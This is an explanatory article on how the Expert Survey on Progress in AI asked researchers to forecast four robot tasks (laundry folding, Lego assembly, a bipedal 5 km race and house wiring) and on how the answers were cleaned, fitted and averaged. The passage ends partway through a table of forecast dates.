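# Physical tasks in surveys of AI researchers: laundry, Lego, house wiring and a robot footrace

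## The surveys and their physical items

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires in which AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do particular tasks. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Most of the tasks, such as translating a text, winning at poker or proving a theorem, need only a computer, but four need a robot.

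- A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a typical employee of a clothing store.
- A robot assembles any Lego set, given the pieces and the instructions.
- A two-legged robot beats the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets.
- A robot installs the electrical wiring in a new home.

Each task on the surveys' list is an item, and four of the items are physical: laundry, Lego, house wiring and a robot footrace. Laundry, Lego and the race date from 2016. The designers added the wiring in 2023, along with six software or mathematics tasks. The race tests locomotion (how a machine gets about), while the other three test manipulation (how it handles objects). The surveys are about AI in general, and only three of the 32 items in 2016 and 2022 were physical, and four of the 39 in 2023.

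### Who answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the main results of the 2016 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), a journal article of October 2025, reports those of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a related survey that a partly different team ran in 2019. That survey is not part of the ESPAI series, but it reused many of the items.

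| Survey | When people answered | Authors invited | Responses | Response rate | Items that need a robot arm or legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | May to June 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 352 | 21% | Laundry, Lego, race |
| Zhang and colleagues | September to October 2019, and March 2020 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2018 | 524 | 20% | Laundry, Lego, IKEA chair |
| ESPAI 2022 | June to August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | 738 | 17% | Laundry, Lego, race |
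| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, 2022 | 2,778 | 15% | Laundry, Lego, race, wiring |

All four surveys went to people who had recently published at a leading venue for AI research. NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML are two of the main machine-learning conferences. The 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal, JMLR, and none of the six is a robotics venue.

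Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They wrote to 1,634 authors and offered a reward. To reduce the risk that only people with strong views about AI would reply, they kept the questionnaire confidential and short (about 12 minutes) and left its subject out of the invitation. They then compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied. Respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,740 against 4,530) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Grace and colleagues call these differences small in their 2017 paper, though the gap in citations seems larger than that. The differences may not matter much, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI, but that check did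 not cover the physical items.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated an earlier survey with almost all the questions unchanged. The team reached about 4,271 of that year's authors. It could approach only a random half of them, because the other half had been assigned to another survey. Anyone who had taken part in 2016 or 2019 got their old questions again, so that analysts could follow the same people over time. Of the 738 people who started the survey, 536 finished it.

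The 2023 survey tried to reach many more people. The team sent messages to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot that offered $50 to about a thousand people and nothing to another thousand. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everybody. The response rate was 15%. Grace and colleagues cite a review of 199 surveys that suggests a rate of about 10% for a mailing of this size.

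If authors at the four venues added in 2023 think differently from authors at NeurIPS and ICML, forecasts could change between 2022 and 2023 without anybody changing their mind. This effect looks small for the physical items. Within the 2023 sample, the forecast dates at which the race, laundry and Lego reach an even chance each differ by less than three months between people who had published at the two original conferences and people who had not.

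A comparison of 369 people who replied to the 2023 survey with 589 who did not found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who replied. The survey's questions are about what the best-resourced labs could do, and many of those labs belong to companies, so the people best placed to know are probably under-represented. The comparison does not show whether this makes the forecast dates earlier or later.

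### How many people stand behind each date

Each respondent saw only a few items, so the totals in the table overstate the evidence for any single one. In 2023 each respondent got four of the 39 items, which left around 250 estimates per item. The 2016 survey had far fewer, with 30 people answering about laundry, 28 about the race and 35 about Lego.

With so few answers, a handful of unusual ones can shift the result. Zhang and colleagues reprint the spread of the 2016 answers. Fourteen of the people asked about laundry estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, and their answers ranged from one year to a hundred. A gap of a year or two between a 2016 date and a later one for the same physical item is therefore weak evidence that opinion changed. The 2023 dates are more reliable, at least as a record of what this population thought.

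### What changed in 2019

The 2019 survey only partly fills the long gap between the first two ESPAI surveys on physical items. Zhang and colleagues kept 18 of the original items, including laundry and Lego, but dropped the race. They added an item on self-driving vehicles and a test of manipulation, in which a fully autonomous robot assembles an IKEA chair faster than the median human using only the standard instructions.

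Each respondent forecast three items. The team analyzed 296 of the 524 responses after removing incomplete and illogical ones. These included 36 forecasts for laundry, 34 for Lego and 45 for the chair, about as many per item as in 2016.

The laundry item kept its wording, but the Lego item changed. The ESPAI version requires the robot to use non-specialised hardware. The 2019 version is easier because it allows specialised hardware, so a machine designed only for Lego would count.

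The more important change is in the question asked about every item. Respondents to the ESPAI surveys estimate when a task will be feasible, while respondents in 2019 estimated when it would be "achieved and made public". Zhang and colleagues changed the wording because the new version makes it easier to tell whether a forecast has come true, but the two sets of dates therefore refer to different events. They argue that the dates can still be compared in one direction. Achieving something in public is harder than being able to do it, so if the 2019 date is earlier than the 2016 date, beliefs must have changed. If it is later, the extra years may only be the expected wait between ability and demonstration.

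This reasoning is sound for laundry but not for Lego. The new question made the Lego task harder, but the looser hardware rule made it easier, so an earlier date could come from the hardware rule alone. AI Impacts is stricter and regards much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable with its own surveys, because small changes in wording have produced large changes in the answers.

The 2019 team also wrote again to all 352 people from 2016, which is in principle the best way to learn whether individuals had changed their minds. Only 84 replied, and the analysts could match just five people's forecasts for laundry and four people's for Lego, too few to support any conclusion about robots.

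### What "feasible" means

ESPAI respondents who date the laundry item are predicting when the task will be feasible, not when shops will have folding robots. Under the survey's definition, a task is feasible once at least one of the world's best-resourced labs would need less than a year to get a machine to do it. Respondents are to ignore whether any lab would choose to try.

The definition's standard is the strongest lab in the world rather than a typical one. The lab may also take up to a year, so even if it started on the day a task became feasible, it might not have a working robot until nearly a year later. For a task such as sorting a list, the lab would spend that time writing and training software, but for a footrace it might also have to build legs, and the definition does not exempt hardware from the time limit.

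ESPAI's definition of "feasible" sets no limit on cost. A robot that folded shirts at the right speed and quality would satisfy the laundry item even if it cost a hundred times as much as the employee. The survey's broadest question does include cost. It concerns "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The clause about choice most affects how the forecasts can be checked. A demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may mean either that the task is still too hard or that no well-funded lab has tried it. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with an item about a machine beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. It was among the items respondents expected soonest, but no machine had done it by 2022. The organisers of the Angry Birds contest suspected that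 the problem was still too difficult, while Zhang and colleagues allowed that it might already be feasible and that no large actor had put in the effort. The same doubt applies to house wiring, since a lab could be capable of it and see no reason to spend a year on it.

The aggregate forecast is the average of the probability curves that the analysts fit to each respondent's answers. The 50% year is the year when that average curve reaches 50%.

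### Why a survey about human-level AI asks about laundry

The surveys are best known for their forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, but these are a poor test of AI researchers' foresight because they will take decades to check. The 2016 aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, or by about 2061.

The narrow items were expected much sooner. In 2016 the respondents as a group gave 20 of the 32 at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, a period that ended in the middle of 2026. In 2017 Grace and colleagues asked why anyone should think AI experts can foresee AI progress, noting that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-term study. Part of their answer was that many of the milestones were predicted to occur within a decade, so people could then judge how reliable individual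 experts are.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys kept the test and repeated all the 2016 items, whether or not the designers thought AI had already achieved them. By March 2023, enough of the early forecast dates had passed for Levermore (2023) to start scoring the forecasts on the AI Impacts website. Levermore considered the exercise "probably somewhat informative" and admitted that the verdicts on individual items were somewhat subjective, as one would expect when the standard is what a lab could do.

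It is less clear how much a forecaster's accuracy on the narrow items should affect trust in their forecast of human-level AI. Zhang and colleagues examined 782 forecasts from 266 people and found no statistically significant correlation between expecting robots and essay-writing machines soon and expecting human-level machines soon. A person's record on laundry or Lego might still be evidence of their general judgement, but it is not an early check on their date for human-level AI. The dates for the physical items are probably most useful as evidence about robots.

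## What each item asks a robot to do

Grace (2017) called the original 32 items "narrow, relatively well defined" tasks. They are, compared with human-level AI, but their wording omits details needed to judge a real robot, such as how many shirts it must fold or whether it may try twice. The designers seem to have expected some confusion. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* includes an optional question, for a random subset of respondents, about how they had interpreted the tasks.

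The laundry, Lego and race items are worded identically in the 2016 and 2022 questionnaires, and Grace and colleagues report in their 2025 article that all 32 items were unchanged in 2023. Rewording therefore cannot explain differences between the ESPAI dates for these three older items.

### Laundry

The whole item reads: "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee." A judge would have to compare the robot's folding with that employee's in both quality and speed.

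- The machine folds laundry.
- The result is at least as good as the median employee's.
- The machine is at least as fast as the median employee.

The robot has to meet the last two conditions together, so it fails if it is either slow or sloppy. The standard is the median employee, who folds well below the level of the best. The survey doesn't specify a time per garment or a standard of neatness, so a judge would first have to time and grade some real employees.

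It is not clear what counts as laundry. The word suggests a household basket with socks, sheets and towels in it, while a clothing store employee mostly folds shirts, jumpers and trousers. The store's clothes seem the better test, because the employee's typical speed is for folding those.

The starting point also matters, because pulling one shirt out of a tangled heap and finding its shoulders may take a robot longer than folding it. A fair test would give the robot and several employees the same mixed pile and count how many garments each folds well in an hour. An hour-long test is better than timing a single shirt because it includes the time a robot loses when it drops something or has to start again.

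The laundry item does not restrict the hardware. A purpose-built folding machine with no arms could pass if it did the whole job. A machine that needed a person to spread each shirt flat on it would not be doing the whole job, because the employee does that step alone.

### Lego

In the LEGO task, the robot must physically build "any LEGO set" from its pieces and instructions, using "non-specialized" hardware.

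- The robot builds with real bricks, not in a simulation.
- It can build any set.
- It works from the pieces and the instructions.
- Its hardware is not specialised.

The Lego item has no time limit and doesn't require the robot to match a human, so a robot could take a week over a set that a child builds in an afternoon. The IKEA chair item in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is stricter about speed, because the robot must beat a human's pace. But it covers only a chair, whereas "any LEGO set" includes everything from a handful of large bricks to thousands of small parts, some of them flexible.

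Nobody could test every Lego set, so a judge might pick several at random once the developers had stopped changing the robot. The judge would then have to decide how many mistakes to allow and what counts as instructions. "Instructions" most naturally means the picture booklet in the box. Interpreting those pictures is a large part of the task, and a robot given a computer file with the exact position of every brick wouldn't have to do it.

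The hardest word to apply is "non-specialized". One reasonable test is whether the same hardware could do an unrelated job without modification. A standard industrial arm with a two-fingered gripper would pass, and a machine that feeds bricks down chutes would not. Careful judges could disagree about a standard arm with fingertips moulded to fit Lego studs. The restriction covers only hardware, so a lab may train the robot's software on nothing but Lego.

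Lego is the only physical item with a note about the state of the art. According to the note, "Fu 2016" had joined single large Lego pieces. The cited work, *One-Shot Learning of Manipulation Skills with Online Dynamics Adaptation* (2015), is about how a robot can learn a new skill quickly. The robot starts with a rough model, learned on other tasks, of how its movements affect the things around it, and corrects that model as it works. A simple linear model was enough for some behaviours, but a neural network let the robot complete more complex ones. Building a whole set is much harder, because the robot must also follow instructions, find the right small part and keep the growing structure from falling apart.

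By October 2023 the Lego note described work about eight years old. AI Impacts had revised the background notes for two software items, on Atari games and sorting numbers, by 2022 to account for later progress, but left the Lego note unchanged. An old and modest result might make the task look further off than it was. But everyone who got the item saw the same note, so the survey results cannot show whether it changed anyone's answer.

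### The race

The race item is to "beat the fastest human runners" over 5 km "through city streets using a bipedal robot body".

- The distance is 5 km.
- The course runs through city streets.
- The robot moves on two legs.
- It is faster than the fastest people.

The human standard for the footrace is much higher than for laundry. A robot that outran 99.9% of people would still fail. Zhang and colleagues were equally strict about an item on the video game StarCraft. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server, but they counted this as only close to meeting the standard because AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players.

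"Beat" and "race" suggest that the robot and the humans run in the same race, but the fastest runners in the world may not agree to race a robot. Comparing the robot's time with the 5 km road record would be a sensible substitute if the courses were similar. Winning a local race would not be enough, nor would being faster over 100 metres, since the robot has to run the full 5 km.

The footrace item doesn't mention traffic, pedestrians, hills or sharp corners, so a closed, flat road in a city would probably qualify, but a running track or a treadmill would not.

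The robot in the footrace needs two legs but not arms, a head or human proportions. There is no height limit, so its legs could be twice as long as a person's. Wheels on the feet would go against the ordinary meaning of "bipedal".

### House wiring

The wiring item specifies in more detail what the robot may know. The robot gets a one-sentence description of the task and the information a person would get, for instance about the house. It must then "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home, without more input from humans".

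- The instruction is one sentence long.
- Any other information is what a human worker would get.
- The robot does the physical installation itself.
- The building is a new home.
- Nobody gives the robot further input.

The wiring item sets no standard of quality, which is odd because bad wiring can start a fire. Any sensible judge would want the wiring to work and to pass the inspection that an electrician's work must pass, but the item includes neither requirement. It also sets no time limit and doesn't restrict hardware, so different machines could share the work.

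"The same information you would give a human" depends on the human. An experienced electrician already knows the regulations and needs plans of the house, while a beginner would also need a textbook. The experienced electrician is the more natural comparison, because experienced electricians normally do this job. The robot's task is harder in one respect, since electricians can ask questions when the plans do not match the building and the robot may not.

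The words "a new home" make the task easier in two ways. Electricians usually run cables through a new house while its walls are still open, whereas rewiring an old one means working behind finished surfaces. The wording is also "a" home, while the Lego item's is "any" set. Taken literally, this means one success would be enough, even in a house the lab chose or designed to suit its robot. Most respondents probably imagined an ordinary new house, and a judge should assume one too.

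### Remote control, batteries and repeated attempts

Of the four physical items, only wiring explicitly rules out human help. All seven items added in 2023 contain some version of the phrase "without more input from humans". Of the 32 older items, only the one on proving mathematical theorems includes the word "autonomously".

A remote-controlled robot would not satisfy the other three items. In the instruction above the list, respondents are asked when "the following AI tasks" will be feasible, and if an operator steers every movement, the folding or running is the operator's achievement. Partial help is harder to classify, such as an operator taking over only when the robot gets stuck or a helper picking up a dropped sock. One workable rule is to disallow help that replaces the skill in question and allow help that any machine needs, such as being carried to the start line.

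By this rule, a battery swap is acceptable for laundry or Lego, as long as the laundry clock keeps running. The race clock should keep running too, and the same robot should cover the whole distance, as a human runner does. For wiring, a strict judge might count a person changing the battery as human input, while a more lenient judge would say that "input" means information. The lab could avoid the dispute by using a charging dock.

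None of the items specifies a number of attempts. One win would be enough for the race, because a runner can set a record with a single run. A robot that failed to fold one shirt in five would not be folding laundry "as well" as a typical employee, who hardly ever fails. Reliability matters even more for wiring. The reliability required for Lego is not obvious, and a forecaster who pictured one lucky success might give a much earlier date than one who pictured a dependable machine.

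### Hard cases for "feasible"

The survey counts a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, so a task can be feasible before any robot has met its conditions.

Suppose that on 1 June 2026 a lab demonstrates a robot meeting every condition of an item. In mid-June 2025 the lab was less than a year from finishing, so the task was already feasible. It therefore became feasible at least about a year before anybody saw it done, and possibly earlier if the lab started late or worked slowly. This assumes that the lab's earlier work counts as a head start. If the lab had to begin from nothing, finishing a five-year project would not show that anyone could have done the task in one year.

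Levermore allowed for this delay when scoring the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Levermore counted only events forecast for the first five and a half years, then checked whether AI had publicly achieved them by the time of scoring. A task can be feasible without AI having publicly done it, so Levermore thinks this count of public achievements is probably too low.

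A robot that folds only towels has not met the laundry item, however fast it is, because towels are flat rectangles and a shop employee also has to fold clothes with sleeves and collars. The task might still be feasible if a leading lab could get from towels to shirts within a year. The towel robot is some evidence that a lab could, but how much depends on how different the two problems are. A judge who declares laundry feasible because a robot can fold towels is therefore making their own forecast.

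A robot that builds a single Lego set with a custom gripper is further from passing. It doesn't meet the requirement to build any set, and the gripper probably violates the hardware condition. If the robot only replays movements that engineers planned for that set, it isn't working from the instructions either. A judge could call the Lego item feasible on this evidence only by believing that a lab could fix all of these problems within a year.

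The most difficult case is a task that no lab has tried, as may be true of wiring a whole house. How much the absence of a demonstration tells us depends on how likely we would be to see one if the task were feasible. Let p be the probability, before looking for demonstrations, that the task is feasible, and let a be the chance that some lab would by now have shown it in public if it were. If a search then finds no demonstration, the probability that the task is feasible becomes

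p(1 − a) / (1 − pa).

If p starts at 50% and a is only 10%, because labs have little interest in the task, finding no demonstration lowers the probability to about 47%. If a is 90%, because many rich labs are competing to do the task, the probability falls to about 9%. These values of a are only illustrations, but laundry is probably nearer the second case than wiring is, because folding clothes is a popular way to show off a robot.

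### Short labels

Charts and articles about the surveys usually replace the full items with short labels, some of which change the task. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, lists the laundry item as "Fold laundry as well as the best humans". This raises the standard from the median employee to the best humans and drops the condition about speed. Lubin, in *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, made a smaller change, writing that machines would fold laundry "better than" the median employee, though the item only requires them to be as good.

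| Where the label appears | Laundry | Race | Lego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2017 | Fold Laundry | 5km Race in City (bipedal robot vs. human) | Assemble any LEGO |
| Levermore | Fold laundry as well as humans | Beat a human in a 5km race | Assemble any LEGO |
| Alexander | Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Beat the best humans in a 5K race | Physically assemble any Lego set |
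| Grace and colleagues, 2025 | Fold laundry | 5km city race as bipedal robot (superhuman) | Assemble LEGO given instructions |

The labels can make an item seem harder or easier than it is. A reader who relied on Alexander's label might fail a robot that had matched the median shop employee. Under Levermore's label for the race, a wheeled machine that overtook a jogger would seem to pass. None of the Lego labels mentions non-specialised hardware, which may decide whether a particular robot counts.

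The survey papers are more careful but not free of the problem. Grace and colleagues chose items for the main chart of their 2017 paper that a short label could describe accurately, including all three physical items. Yet the caption describes every item on the chart as matching or surpassing "human expert/professional performance". This description fits the race, but it fits laundry only if an ordinary shop employee counts as a professional folder, and it does not fit Lego, which has no human standard. The 2025 article states that its chart labels are summaries. One label changes the wiring item's "new home" to "a house", which a reader could easily take to include rewiring an old one.

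## How survey answers become a single date

Respondents to the ESPAI surveys type three numbers for each item and never draw or see a probability curve. The analysts clean these answers, combine them into an aggregate forecast and count forward from the survey to the date when that forecast reaches 50%.

A random half of respondents get the fixed-probabilities framing and estimate how many years it will take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get the fixed-years framing and estimate the chance that the task will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person keeps the same framing throughout. Both framings give the analysts three pairs of a year and a probability.

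### Cleaning the answers

The chance that a task will be feasible within 20 years cannot be lower than the chance within 10. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues therefore removed 555 answers in which the probabilities fell over time. They removed another 117 in which the three probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These people had probably treated the three periods as separate and divided 100% between them.

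Another 568 answers were incomplete, and 116 lacked a usable number. In total, the analysts dropped about 1,360 of 17,793 answers, or just under 8%, across all the timing questions, not only those about physical tasks. The share in 2022 was about 4%.

Some answers only needed correcting. If someone wrote "2033" when the question asked for a number of years, the analysts changed it to 10, and they read "<20" as 20.

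The analysts kept answers of "never" or "infinity" in the data by replacing them with numbers. In 2023 they used 100,000,000 years, whereas in 2022 they had used the largest number of years that any other respondent gave.

### Fitting a curve to one person's answers

Three points do not give the chance for the years in between, so the analysts fit a gamma distribution to them. Its formula is

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k),

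where t is the number of years since the survey. The denominator, which includes the gamma function Γ, only makes the total probability equal 1. The chance that the task is feasible by year t, written F(t), is the area under f between 0 and t.

The curve has two adjustable numbers, the scale θ and the shape k. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling θ doubles the number of years until each date. A larger k clusters the probability more tightly around the average date, which is kθ years away. If k is 1, a task that is not yet feasible has the same chance of becoming feasible in every coming year. If k is larger than 1, that chance starts small and grows.

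AI Impacts gives the median 2016 answers for laundry, in the fixed-probabilities framing, as 2 years for a 10% chance, 5.5 years for 50% and 10 years for 90%. These are the medians for three separate questions, so perhaps no individual gave all three answers, but they can serve as an example of a typical respondent's answers.

A shape of 3 and a scale of 2 years fit these answers well. When k is 3, the chance by year t is

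F(t) = 1 − e^(−x) (1 + x + x²/2), with x = t/θ.

At two years x is 1, so F is 1 − 0.368 × 2.5, or about 8%. The table gives the other two points and a worse curve for comparison.

| Years after the survey | Median response | Curve with k = 3, θ = 2 | Curve with k = 1, θ = 7.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8.0% | 22.4% |
| 5.5 | 50% | 51.9% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 90% | 87.5% | 71.8% |
| Sum of squared errors | – | 0.0013 | 0.048 |

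The analysts choose k and θ by least squares. For each candidate curve, they square the gap between the curve and the answer at each of the three points and add up the squares, then choose the curve with the smallest total. The second curve is almost exactly right at 50%, but it is far too flat, so its total is more than 30 times the first curve's. A computer would adjust the first curve slightly to shrink its total further. Before that adjustment, the first curve crosses 50% after about 5.3 years.

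### Averaging the curves

The analysts then average the respondents' probabilities at each point in time. The resulting aggregate forecast is the chance you would get by picking a respondent at random and trusting their curve.

The combined 50% year is not the average of the individual 50% years. For example, two invented respondents might both have curves with a shape of 3. The first curve has a scale of 1.5 years and reaches 50% after 4 years. The second has a scale of 7.5 years and reaches 50% after 20 years.

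| Years after the survey | Quick respondent | Slow respondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 8 | 90% | 9% | 50% |
| 12 | 99% | 22% | 60% |
| 20 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The average of 4 and 20 years is 12, but the average curve crosses 50% after about 8.1 years. By then the respondent with the earlier forecast is nearly certain, so the average reaches 50% with only a little probability from the other.

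Averaging probabilities also means that the 100,000,000 years used in place of "never" has little effect on the final date. Suppose that one respondent in ten answers "never" to all three questions and that everybody else has the laundry curve above. The average reaches 50% when the other nine reach about 56%, which moves the 50% point from 5.3 to 5.8 years. Replacing "never" with a thousand years would give the same result, and Grace and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the number they chose.

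Averaging the years themselves would give a useless forecast. In 2023, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the automation of every occupation to reach a 50% chance. Their median answer was 70 years, and their mean was about 784,000.

### The two framings give different answers

The two framings are in principle ways of asking about the same curve, but people who estimate probabilities usually give later forecasts than people who estimate years. The clearest evidence concerns high-level machine intelligence. In 2016, people asked when it would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 40 years, while people asked for the chance of it arriving within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Grace (2022) reports that the aggregate forecast in the 2022 survey was 29 years for those who estimated years and 46 for those who estimated probabilities. In 2023 the figures were 17 and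 34.

For the physical items the evidence is more mixed. These are the median responses from 2016:

| Item | Years until 10% / 50% / 90% | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 2 / 5.5 / 10 | 55% / 95% / 99% |
| Lego | 5 / 10 / 15 | 57.5% / 85% / 99% |
| Race | 5 / 10 / 20 | 30% / 70% / 95% |

For laundry, the people who estimated years put the chance at 90% after ten years, while those who estimated probabilities put it at 55%. The race shows a smaller gap in the same direction, 50% against 30%. For Lego, the gap is slightly reversed at ten years, but the usual pattern returns later, when those who estimated years gave a 90% chance within 15 years and the others gave only 85% within 20. Few people answered each item, and they were split between two framings, so luck could explain much of these differences.

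Levermore (2023) accepts that the effect is common but disputes AI Impacts' claim that it is consistent. Levermore examined a sample of ten items from 2016 that had answers for a ten-year period in both framings, and counted five with later forecasts in the fixed-years framing, three with the same forecast and two with earlier ones. One of the five, transcribing speech, seems to be in the wrong group. Respondents gave it a 65% chance within ten years in the fixed-years framing and 50% in the other, so the fixed-years forecast was earlier. The corrected count is four later, three the same and three earlier.

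Ten items is a small sample, but the published medians allow the same comparison for 24. The fixed-years framing gives later forecasts for 15 of these, the same forecasts for five and earlier ones for four. Levermore is right that there are exceptions, but the fixed-years framing does seem to produce later forecasts in general.

It is unclear why this tendency exists. AI Impacts (2017) calls the evidence for it "modest" and reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, also showed it when they answered similar questions. Perhaps the periods in the question suggest a reasonable timescale. Someone who has just read "10 years, 20 years, 50 years" may feel that a task belongs in that range, even if they might have written "2" in an empty box.

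Nobody knows which framing gives more accurate forecasts, so the analysts combine the two. This seems reasonable, but it makes the 50% year from the aggregate forecast a compromise between two groups who may disagree by many years. In the 2023 survey, the median response for retail salespeople in the fixed-years framing was an even chance by 2043. In the other framing, about 85% of people expected an even chance sooner.

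### Why two figures circulate for one item

Sources give two figures for the 2016 footrace forecast, 10 years and 11.8 years. The first is the median answer to the question about a 50% chance, the kind of figure Levermore uses to score the forecasts. The second comes from the aggregate forecast.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "median", which can mean either the middle respondent's answer or the 50% point of a probability curve. Grace and colleagues used it in the second sense in 2017, when they listed 11.8 years for the race and 8.4 for Lego under "median (years)". AI Impacts later added a note to explain this. Lubin repeated the numbers as "median 50 percent estimates" and wrote about "the median response", which readers would naturally take to mean the middle respondent's answer.

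The median response of 10 years differs from the aggregate forecast because it comes only from people in the fixed-probabilities framing, while the aggregate includes both groups. For the race, the fixed-years group gave median probabilities of 30% within ten years and 70% within twenty, which suggests an even chance at around 15 years. It makes sense that a combined figure falls between 10 and 15 years.

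The other reason is that a median ignores how far away the other answers are, while an average of curves takes that distance into account. If a third person joins the two invented respondents and agrees with the slow one, the median response is 20 years, but the average curve crosses 50% after about 13 years. If the third person agrees with the quick one, the median is 4 years and the average curve crosses 50% after 5.7. The aggregate forecast can therefore be earlier or later than the median response. In 2016 it was later for the race (11.8 years against 10) and earlier for Lego (8.4 years against 10).

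The aggregate forecast is better for comparing one item with another or one ESPAI survey with the next, because it includes all the respondents and the method has stayed nearly the same. Unlike the median response, it also gives a probability for any year. The median response is better for reporting what a typical respondent wrote, or for comparison with another survey that asked the same question in the same framing. It should always be reported with the name of the framing.

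Comparing a median response from one survey with an aggregate forecast from another is a mistake, because it could make opinion on the race or Lego appear to have shifted by well over a year. The real change between 2022 and 2023, averaged over the 32 older items, was only 1.0 years.

### Criticism of the curves and the averaging

The most thorough criticism is Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), which reanalysed the 2023 data. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two of a person's answers but usually not all three. Adamczewski points out that the survey team never explained why they chose it.

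Least squares makes the problem worse. It often fits two answers exactly and the third badly, because an error near 0% or 100% adds little to the squared error even when it greatly changes the forecast. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared error is only about 0.01, but the odds are 777 times higher than the respondent's. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

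Adamczewski recommends replacing the squared error with the log loss. If p is the person's probability and q is the curve's, the log loss at each point is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

This becomes very large when q is close to 0% or 100% and p is not. Adamczewski also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three answers. The flexible curves are proprietary, but the fitted curves are public, so others can check the results.

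None of this changed the aggregate forecasts much. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones were off at 10% or 90%, never at 50%. The criticism therefore matters a lot for studying individual respondents, but much less for estimating the 50% year for laundry.

The choice between mean and median matters more. Adamczewski compared the mean of the curves with their median for two measures of human-level AI and four occupations. In every case the median curve started below the mean curve, later rose above it, and was more concentrated. Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. Adamczewski did not publish the comparison for any physical task.

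A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. The ordinary average of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% barely changes it. The same change lowers the geometric mean of the odds from about 3.2% to 1.0%. But this method fails if anyone's probability is effectively 0% or 100%, which happens in nearly every year of the ESPAI data.

A former AI Impacts employee raises a different objection in the LessWrong post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. Every fitted curve eventually reaches 100%, even if the respondent thinks the task may be impossible. The former employee trusts the curves between the points respondents gave, but not far beyond them.

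Respondents in the fixed-years framing give no probability for any period shorter than ten years, yet the 2016 aggregate forecasts for laundry (5.6 years) and Lego (8.4 years) both cross 50% before then. For about half the respondents, the early part of the curve therefore comes from the gamma formula rather than from an answer. Someone who expects a task to be done next year and someone who expects it in year nine could both answer 100% for all three periods, and the formula would give them the same curve. The 50% years for the easier physical items are probably less precise than their decimal places suggest.

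Adamczewski's other main complaint is about reporting only the 50% year, which leaves out the spread of the forecast. The 2023 aggregate forecast for high-level machine intelligence reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Adamczewski would give at least two points on the curve and also show how much the respondents disagree.

Showing the disagreement matters because an average curve can hide it. The average of the two invented respondents' curves rises from about 25% at 4 years to 75% at 20. One very unsure person could have given the same curve, but these two respondents are each fairly confident and cannot both be right.

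AI Impacts published the critical report on its own website, and its *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2024) describes Adamczewski's changes as improvements. According to Adamczewski, the group plans to use the new code for future surveys. Grace has since defended the surveys more generally in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The October 2025 journal article still uses the gamma distribution and the mean. Its main chart shows only the 50% years, though a chart in the appendix adds the range from 25% to 75%.

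## The dates given from 2016 to 2023 and how they moved

In 2016 the aggregate forecast gave laundry folding an even chance of being feasible by early 2022, assembling any Lego set by late 2024 and the race by early 2028. By October 2023 all three dates had moved later, to about 2030 for laundry and between about 2030 and 2033 for Lego and the race. Respondents expected house wiring, which was new that year, by about 2040.

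The table lists aggregate forecasts and median responses in separate columns. All the median responses come from people who were given the fixed-probabilities framing. The table also includes the IKEA chair task from the 2019 survey for comparison.

| Item | Survey | 50% year (aggregate) | Horizon (aggregate) | 25% to 75% range (aggregate) | Median response for a 50% chance | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
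| Laundry | 2016 | Early 2022 | 5.6 years | 2018 to 2030 | 5.5 years (2021) | 30 |
| Laundry | 2019 | Late 2025 | 6 years | 2022 to 2030 | 10 years (2029) | 36 |
| Laundry | 2022 | – | – | – | 5 years (2027) | Roughly 100 |
| Laundry | 2023 | By about 2030 | Up to about 7 years | – | – | About 250 |
| Lego | 2016 | Late 2024 | 8.4 years | 2019 to 2034 | 10 years (2026) | 35 |
| Lego | 2019 | Late 2026 | 7 years | 2023 to 2034 | 9 years (2028) | 34 |
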